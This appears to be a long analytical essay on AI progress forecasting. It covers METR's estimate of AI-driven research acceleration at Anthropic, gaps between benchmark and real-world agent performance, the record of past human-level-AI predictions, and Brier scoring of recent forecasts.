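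The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

But the interval is too narrow. It covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR found most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. A 1.1-fold acceleration would hardly be noticeable. Most of the METR team still settled on a doubling of the pace, partly because of evidence that isn't public.

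METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is a subjective judgment. Taken at face value, it means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing isn't the explanation. But there are others:

- Anthropic hired many researchers, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.
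- The company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, says that much of its publicly visible speed-up came from catching up with competitors.
- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find, according to Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.
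- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported for an earlier model. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, Thorstad's point about slow components applies. As a commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa notes, if half of researchers' time goes to work that coding can't replace, even instant coding would only double their output.

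Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to verify.

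Both reasons are plausible, and the redactions don't suggest that METR's conclusion is wrong, but they leave readers relying mostly on METR's judgment. METR takes no money from AI companies, which makes that judgment easier to trust. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the study's co-authors a job during the project, and that the co-author declined.

The acceleration doesn't show up in the public time-horizon trend. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the reported figure for November is about 110. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this doesn't mean progress has slowed. The trend also covers all the leading companies, and only the models they have released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence for a sustained acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models,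 and that the released ones could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by normal progress. If the acceleration is real and lasting, the public trend should steepen when comparable models come out, probably during the first half of 2027. Checking for that would be a much better test than arguing further about the redacted evidence.

Until then, dividing the 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 would be a mistake. The 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its own earlier pace, and the public trend already includes several of the models behind that speedup.

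METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, and found none. It isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it learned more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks its estimate could also be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research.

### How agents do on real research

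OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their own researchers' agents do at everyday work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete at these fairly low success rates more than doubled in seven months.

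Naam looks instead at the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time (their 80% horizon). He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible or ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He compares these figures with horizons estimated from benchmarks. Five points on the Epoch index have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so he can estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured. His estimates are about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the agents manage in practice.

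Some of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's human times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code and may finish the same task in a tenth of the time. Naam mentions this factor of ten and replies that the gaps are much larger. But if it applied in full, it would reduce the 33-fold gap to about three- or fourfold.

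The 80% mark is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as written, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, however capable. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

Lee is right about the larger point. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and results that a computer can usually check. As he writes, tasks in a real workplace depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals may change along the way. The work that matters most for automating AI research is like these workplace tasks.

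### What the gap does to a forecast

A constant gap only causes a delay. Making up a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The 41-fold gap at Google would take 19 months. Anyone who expected a milestone in mid-2028 based on benchmarks should then expect it around the end of 2029.

If real work improves more slowly than benchmarks, the gap between them widens every month and the delay grows with it. The table starts from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI in October 2026. It shows when agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a working week or a working year, for three doubling times in real work, with the benchmark doubling time held at 3.6 months.

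| Doubling time in real work | Gap after two years | Week-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | Late 2028 | 2030 |
| 5 months | 120-fold | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 19 months | 1,400-fold | 2038 | 2047 |

The last two rates are rough estimates from OpenAI's figures. They come from treating its two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, and fitting METR's kind of curve to the success rates for March and again for October. On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, a rate of doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17, a rate of doubling every 19 months. The agents became much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but not much more reliable on short ones. This is why OpenAI can report that success has doubled while Naam, using the same company's data,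 reports that the gap is growing.

The data favour a widening gap over a constant one, but they are weak evidence that the gap will keep widening for ten years. They cover seven months at one company, and Google has published figures for only one period, which can't show a trend. The 80% horizons lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range I fitted, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement unless the time estimates fully capture the extra difficulty.

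METR's tests show the risk of extrapolating from a flat 80% horizon. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, although its 50% horizon set a record. Extrapolating from the 80% figures at that point would have predicted very little improvement. But within months, according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours.

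I think the five-month doubling time is the more useful estimate, because the 50% horizon requires much less extrapolation. By that estimate, benchmarks will be about three years ahead of real work by the time agents can do year-long tasks. This gap is a substantial reason to lower a forecast of superintelligence for 2028, a small reason to lower one for 2040, and no reason to lower the forecast that it will eventually arrive.

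A modest gap could matter less than the table suggests, because an AI company doesn't need agents that succeed 80% of the time if it can easily detect failures and try again. If an agent has a 46% success rate and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 84% of the time. But as with the errors in LeCun's argument, this depends on recognising the failures, so retrying helps much more with programs than with research plans.

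### Developer trials

Critics often cite an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The trial is good evidence that the coding tools of early 2025 didn't help experts working in code they knew well. It is also a reason to distrust workers' estimates of their own speed, including the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. It provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026, because AI developers have since replaced all the models involved.

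METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to METR's follow-up trial. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Many developers had also become so used to AI that they kept tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the follow-up is likely to underestimate the benefit.

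A critic who used the 19% slowdown as evidence against rapid progress should also count the change from a slowdown to a speedup as evidence for it, but only as weak evidence, because the second result is quite uncertain.

### Missing economic effects

The commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, which makes him more puzzled that AI has changed so little. He asks where the economic growth and job losses are. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he contrasts people like himself, who look at market indicators, with those who extrapolate from benchmarks, and uses Naam's data to argue that the benchmarks may mislead.

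Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* explains the small effects differently. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, which is slower, and from changes in how organisations work, which are slower still. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. The Faster, Please! piece *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes a similar point about Claude Mythos, whose record on METR's tests wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over their work.

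If adoption is slow, we should expect small economic effects in 2026 whether or not AI is very capable. The more someone relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that adoption is slow, the less they can use small economic effects as evidence that AI lacks ability.

Large gains on a small part of the economy also produce little growth. If AI cut costs by 30% on work that makes up 2% of the economy, total output would rise by about 0.6%, spread over the years the change took. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 32% in four years. An economist relying on national statistics would see little effect at first and then a large one, as with the raw scores in the example of 100 steps.

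Limits on AI's ability are easier to separate from slow adoption in places where adoption is no longer the obstacle, such as OpenAI. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. These researchers use AI as much as they can, and their agents still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Those failures are therefore evidence about ability, or at least about ability in messy surroundings, while the absence of growth in the wider economy is mostly evidence about adoption.

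Slow adoption doesn't fully explain why AI hasn't caused mass job losses. A system that could do any office job as well as a skilled employee, at a fraction of the cost, would require much less reorganisation than electric motors did, because companies could use it like a new remote worker. The lack of mass job losses is therefore strong evidence that nobody sells such a system in 2026, though few people claim that anyone does.

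AI's small economic effects in 2026 are weak evidence against superintelligence by 2030. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance of seeing effects this small if superintelligence is coming by 2030, and a 95% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, which lowers a 20% forecast to about 17%. For superintelligence by 2070, the ratio would be almost exactly one.

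## What early predictions of human-level AI show

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed has been wrong. This record, which sceptics often cite against today's forecasts, is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether human-level AI is close, far off or impossible.

### The famous dates

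The best-known failed predictions come from the founders of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, prepared a lecture that the journal *Operations Research* published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

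For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser went back to the original text of many early predictions of human-level AI. The table lists the most famous ones and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

| Who and when | Wording | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon, 1960 | By 1980, machines would have the ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 article | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | 2000 |
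| Marvin Minsky, 1967 book | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 |
| Minsky, 1970, in *Life* (he denied saying it) | An average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years" | 1978 |
| Moravec, 1977 essay | Human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" | 1980s |
| Moravec, 1988 book | "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" | 2038 |

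Writers usually quote Simon's sentence from his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which makes the predicted date 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, a company with few machines will put them on the accounts and pay people to dig. So Simon did predict that machines would be able to do every job, even though he expected people to keep some of them, and his prediction was wrong.

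The 1970 quotation shouldn't count against Minsky. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Brad Darrach's article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 prediction is much better evidence of what he believed.

Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, separated his dated forecast from his eventual one more carefully than the others did. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build "a really useful artificial brain" within 100 years. He guessed that, if it happened, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The dated forecast failed, but the 100-year period doesn't end until 2059. Even his 1965 forecast was a smaller mistake than it looks,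 because he only called the outcome "more probable than not", and a well-calibrated forecaster can be wrong about such outcomes almost half the time.

Good's predicted dates also moved later. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion in science in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. The milestones differ slightly, but the date slipped 16 years in eight. The simple hazard-rate formula predicts exactly this slip, since each failed year moves the median two years later, although it can also look like Good was making excuses.

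In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) argued that human-level AI was possible because evolution had produced intelligence several times, in octopuses and birds as well as mammals. This partly weakens the objection that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, though only one of those lines led to a species that builds computers. Moravec blamed the lack of progress on computers that were up to a million times too slow, and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

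Moravec's dates for the hardware turned out much better than his dates for AI. By 1988, in *Mind Children*, he put the brain's power at 10 trillion operations a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech had just passed that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Nobody had human-level AI at that point. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's power to 100 trillion operations a second, and he expected a personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030.

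Simon, Minsky, Good and Moravec were wrong about how long it would take for a machine to match a human mind, but their missed dates don't refute the claim that a machine could do so.

### How many people believed the early dates?

Muehlhauser finds that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate how widespread it was. Most early AI papers give no date for human-level AI, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about the subject. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, the Bell Labs research director John Pierce heard John McCarthy's case for optimism and said he was "not at all converted".

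The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. It is the one early sample that didn't depend on who chose to speak in public. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly said more than 50.

Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, so the popular story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s is wrong about at least two decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs that encoded experts' rules. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior AI researchers warned their field against raising expectations too high.

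Muehlhauser guesses that if he had looked into the question at the time, he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he can't be sure, because he knows how things turned out. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether a careful outsider could have known better. They write that, by all the usual signs of reliability, the scientists who planned the Dartmouth workshop should have made better predictions than an outside critic like Dreyfus, but they made worse ones. If this is right, a forecaster's standing in the field is a poor reason to believe the date they predict for human-level AI.

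### Ninety-five predictions

People often joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tests this claim. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI. Depending on the form of the prediction, he used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human level, he used that date unchanged.

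Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

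Their explanation is that experts make good judgments when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on human-level AI. They also argue that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought it probably wasn't about to be solved, but nobody could say when it would be.

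The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, and they agreed that this was an error. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

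Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, this time counting those that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. They made up 54% of predictions by people working specifically on general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. The cluster remains, but it is strongest among enthusiasts. Each group is small, so the differences are only suggestive.

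The collection has other problems. The research group AI Impacts cut it from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and surveys that the original had counted as one person's prediction. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people give in surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 predictions come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, belonged to the futurist circle, so the institute's researchers may have found the predictions that were easiest for them to find.

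### Why every prediction that has come due has failed

Even a perfect collection would have a more basic problem. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2027. On the last day of 2026, every prediction that had come due would have been wrong. The same would be true if it arrived in 2100, or never:

P(all due predictions failed | arrival in 2027) = P(all due predictions failed | never) = 1

Every prediction that human-level AI would exist by now would have failed whether it is impossible or just takes longer than predicted. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, so the 100% failure rate isn't evidence for either explanation. Predictions of controlled, powered flight had also all failed by November 1903, a month before the Wright brothers flew.

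Seventy years without human-level AI are evidence that the problem is hard, and the strength of that evidence depends on how easy someone expected the problem to be. But a forecaster who has already lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of success because of those years shouldn't lower it again because early predictions failed, since the predictions failed only because human-level AI didn't arrive in those same years. If a thousand people had predicted that it would arrive by 1980, instead of a handful, it would be no less likely to arrive by 2030.

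A prediction that human-level AI will never come can't be confirmed by any particular date, and it can be proved wrong only if someone builds it. Until then, the only clear failures are optimistic predictions whose dates have passed. If someone does build it, people will also collect statements that it was impossible.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains another reason why comparing failed predictions with all predictions is misleading. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 failed predictions had time horizons similar to those of the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably share the failed ones' flaws. But predictions with short horizons come due first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the 10-year predictions had failed, but only two-thirds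 of the 20-year ones and a third of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions would then be half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. So if the failures have the same mix of horizons as the whole collection, the older and newer predictions must differ.

AI Impacts also compared older and newer predictions directly, which avoids this bias. Predictions from before and after 2000 appear to put human-level AI about equally far in the future. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All of them gave less than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The similarity before and after 2000 is some evidence that forecasters haven't learned much from the passing decades, but it is weak, because most of the predictions were made within about 20 years of each other and a forecaster can reasonably keep predicting the same number of years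 as time passes.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Believers in eventual superintelligence also cite failed predictions, including Wilbur Wright's about flight and Rutherford's about atomic energy. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person plane that nobody would ever build a bigger one. We remember these remarks because they were wrong, and such lists contain mostly denials because the technologies arrived.

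For AI, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) selects in the other direction, accepting only predictions that have failed or are still open, so successes cannot improve the record it shows. It also counts some doubtful cases as failures. It includes the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied. It marks Moravec's 1988 forecast as having failed in 2010, although that was his date for the hardware, and his book's opening line, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, predicts robots with human intelligence by 2038. It also treats the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years as refuted, although he said in the same essay that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

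A fairer test scores every item on a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel rated fewer than half of all the forecasts as correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications as correct.

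If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener's confidence was about right for computing but far too high for most other things. Albright credits their success in computing to steady trends in cost and capability that they could extrapolate. Moravec's record fits this pattern, because the price of computing followed a trend but the arrival of human-level AI didn't. The accuracy of past computing forecasts is therefore a reason to trust projections of chips and data centres, but much less of a reason to trust a predicted date for superintelligence.

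Forecasters also shouldn't score their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers score the predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. The volunteers found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate.

### How far to discount a confident date

The failed predictions can show which ways of predicting human-level AI work badly, though not when it will arrive. Many of AI's founders believed that a program that could master chess would contain the core of human intelligence. Moravec assumed that intelligence would follow once computers were fast enough. Others relied on a feeling about how hard the remaining problems were. Anyone who uses these methods today deserves less trust because the methods have failed before.

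Suppose, as an invented example, that a method for dating AI has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound method gives a date that is too early 30% of the time, and an unsound one 90% of the time. After one date that proves too early, the chance that the method is sound drops to 25%. Someone then uses the method again and announces an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2030. A reader who would otherwise have said 20% should give the new forecast 25% of the weight and their own estimate the other 75%, and end up at 35%.

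Forecasters should also give wider ranges. Good's 20-year estimate allowed for an error of a factor of 1.5 either way, but 67 years have passed since he made it, so he needed a factor of at least 3.4. For someone who now expects human-level AI in four years, Good's margin gives a range of about three to six years, while a factor of 3.4 gives about one to 14. McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years was safe but too wide to be of much use.

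This discount applies to methods, so it doesn't fully apply to a forecaster with a new method. Someone who extrapolates measured abilities can also predict next year's results and learn from the errors, which gives them the feedback that Simon and Minsky lacked.

The same discount applies to confident sceptics' forecasts. If a sceptic's method has a 25% chance of being sound and yields a 1% chance of human-level AI by 2050, a reader who would otherwise have estimated 60% should lower that to about 45%.

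## How forecasts made since 2020 have scored

Unlike Simon and Minsky, forecasters since 2020 have made many predictions that state a probability and can be checked within a few years. Most of them underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. Company leaders often predicted more progress than occurred, while forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been roughly right so far.

### How to score a probability

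The standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting mostly geopolitical events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both scores are terrible, since 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If AI had fallen short, both groups would have scored below 0.01, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

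Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.30 if she rounds down to zero. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, though, because even a perfectly calibrated one who gives events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen.

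### The forecasting panels

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

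| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for them would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

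Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters had, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule of trusting whoever expects faster technological progress.

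Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and these methods do well on such questions.

The institute began a second panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the Riemann proof counts, the forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the event happened 14 years before the deadline. The score doesn't depend on when the event happens, as long as it happens by the deadline.

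*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports other forecasts from the panel. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most of the panel's predictions are for dates that haven't arrived yet. *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and find cancer cures by itself. A commenter there argues that this misreports the experts' answers.

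Forecasts of benchmark scores are sometimes nearly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from another survey with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. All three forecasts were too low, but the FrontierMath forecast was only slightly so. Forecasters can evidently learn from their mistakes, so someone who automatically adds a few years of progress to every new forecast might overshoot.

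### What researchers expected from AI in mathematics

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys can also be biased because people who choose to work in a field may be unusually optimistic about it.

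The median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. As in earlier rounds, the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. The median for automating every occupation was 2098.

The survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives the median as about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the median in the 2023 survey was 27 years away, or about 2050. So this date moved later, while the date for AI surpassing people at every task moved earlier. It is hard to see why machines that had surpassed people at every task, including mathematics, would need another 12 years to solve such a problem. The researchers probably hadn't thought carefully about how the two answers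 fit together.

A Brier score can't be calculated from a median alone, because a median doesn't give the chance of success by 2026. If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 2054 would imply about a 5% chance of success by the end of 2026. Whether the milestone has been reached depends on two results, which came from different people and were checked in different ways.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that it can. The company released a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in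 its headline but noted that it was controversial.

A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside their team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that a numerical certificate the proof needs was still unreleased on 25 November.

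Alpöge's other announcement that day, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has been checked much more strongly. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and within a day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library had run it through several independent checkers. A checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the organisations' joint statement, which certifies "both the statement and the proof", although Hindustan Times said that no outsider had reported confirming the statement. The organisations' endorsement covers the original hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)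 explains that the code also contains a claimed proof of a more general version.

Neither result has won a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years afterwards and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. But a forecaster can reasonably count a proof long before the institute awards a prize for it.

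The Riemann proof easily meets the second panel's standard of substantial help from AI. It less clearly meets the survey's standard, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the survey question better, since OpenAI credits it to an AI system, but it has been checked less completely. Either way, the researchers' median now looks about 28 years too late.

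The Riemann hypothesis may also have been easier to solve than people thought. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If his proof is correct, one person could solve the problem in 2026, which makes Claude's contribution somewhat less extraordinary.

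In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists recruited by OpenAI accept the proof. The physicist Edward Witten guesses that the second half is "pretty far off", but his guess can't be scored because it has no date or probability.

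### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well, and contrasts it with the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold. The comparison is a little unfair, because Williams sets the tournament's worst forecast about AI tests against a scenario that became famous partly for doing well. Other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that are now mostly forgotten. A scenario also has no probabilities, so a reader has to judge which details mattered and how accurate they were.

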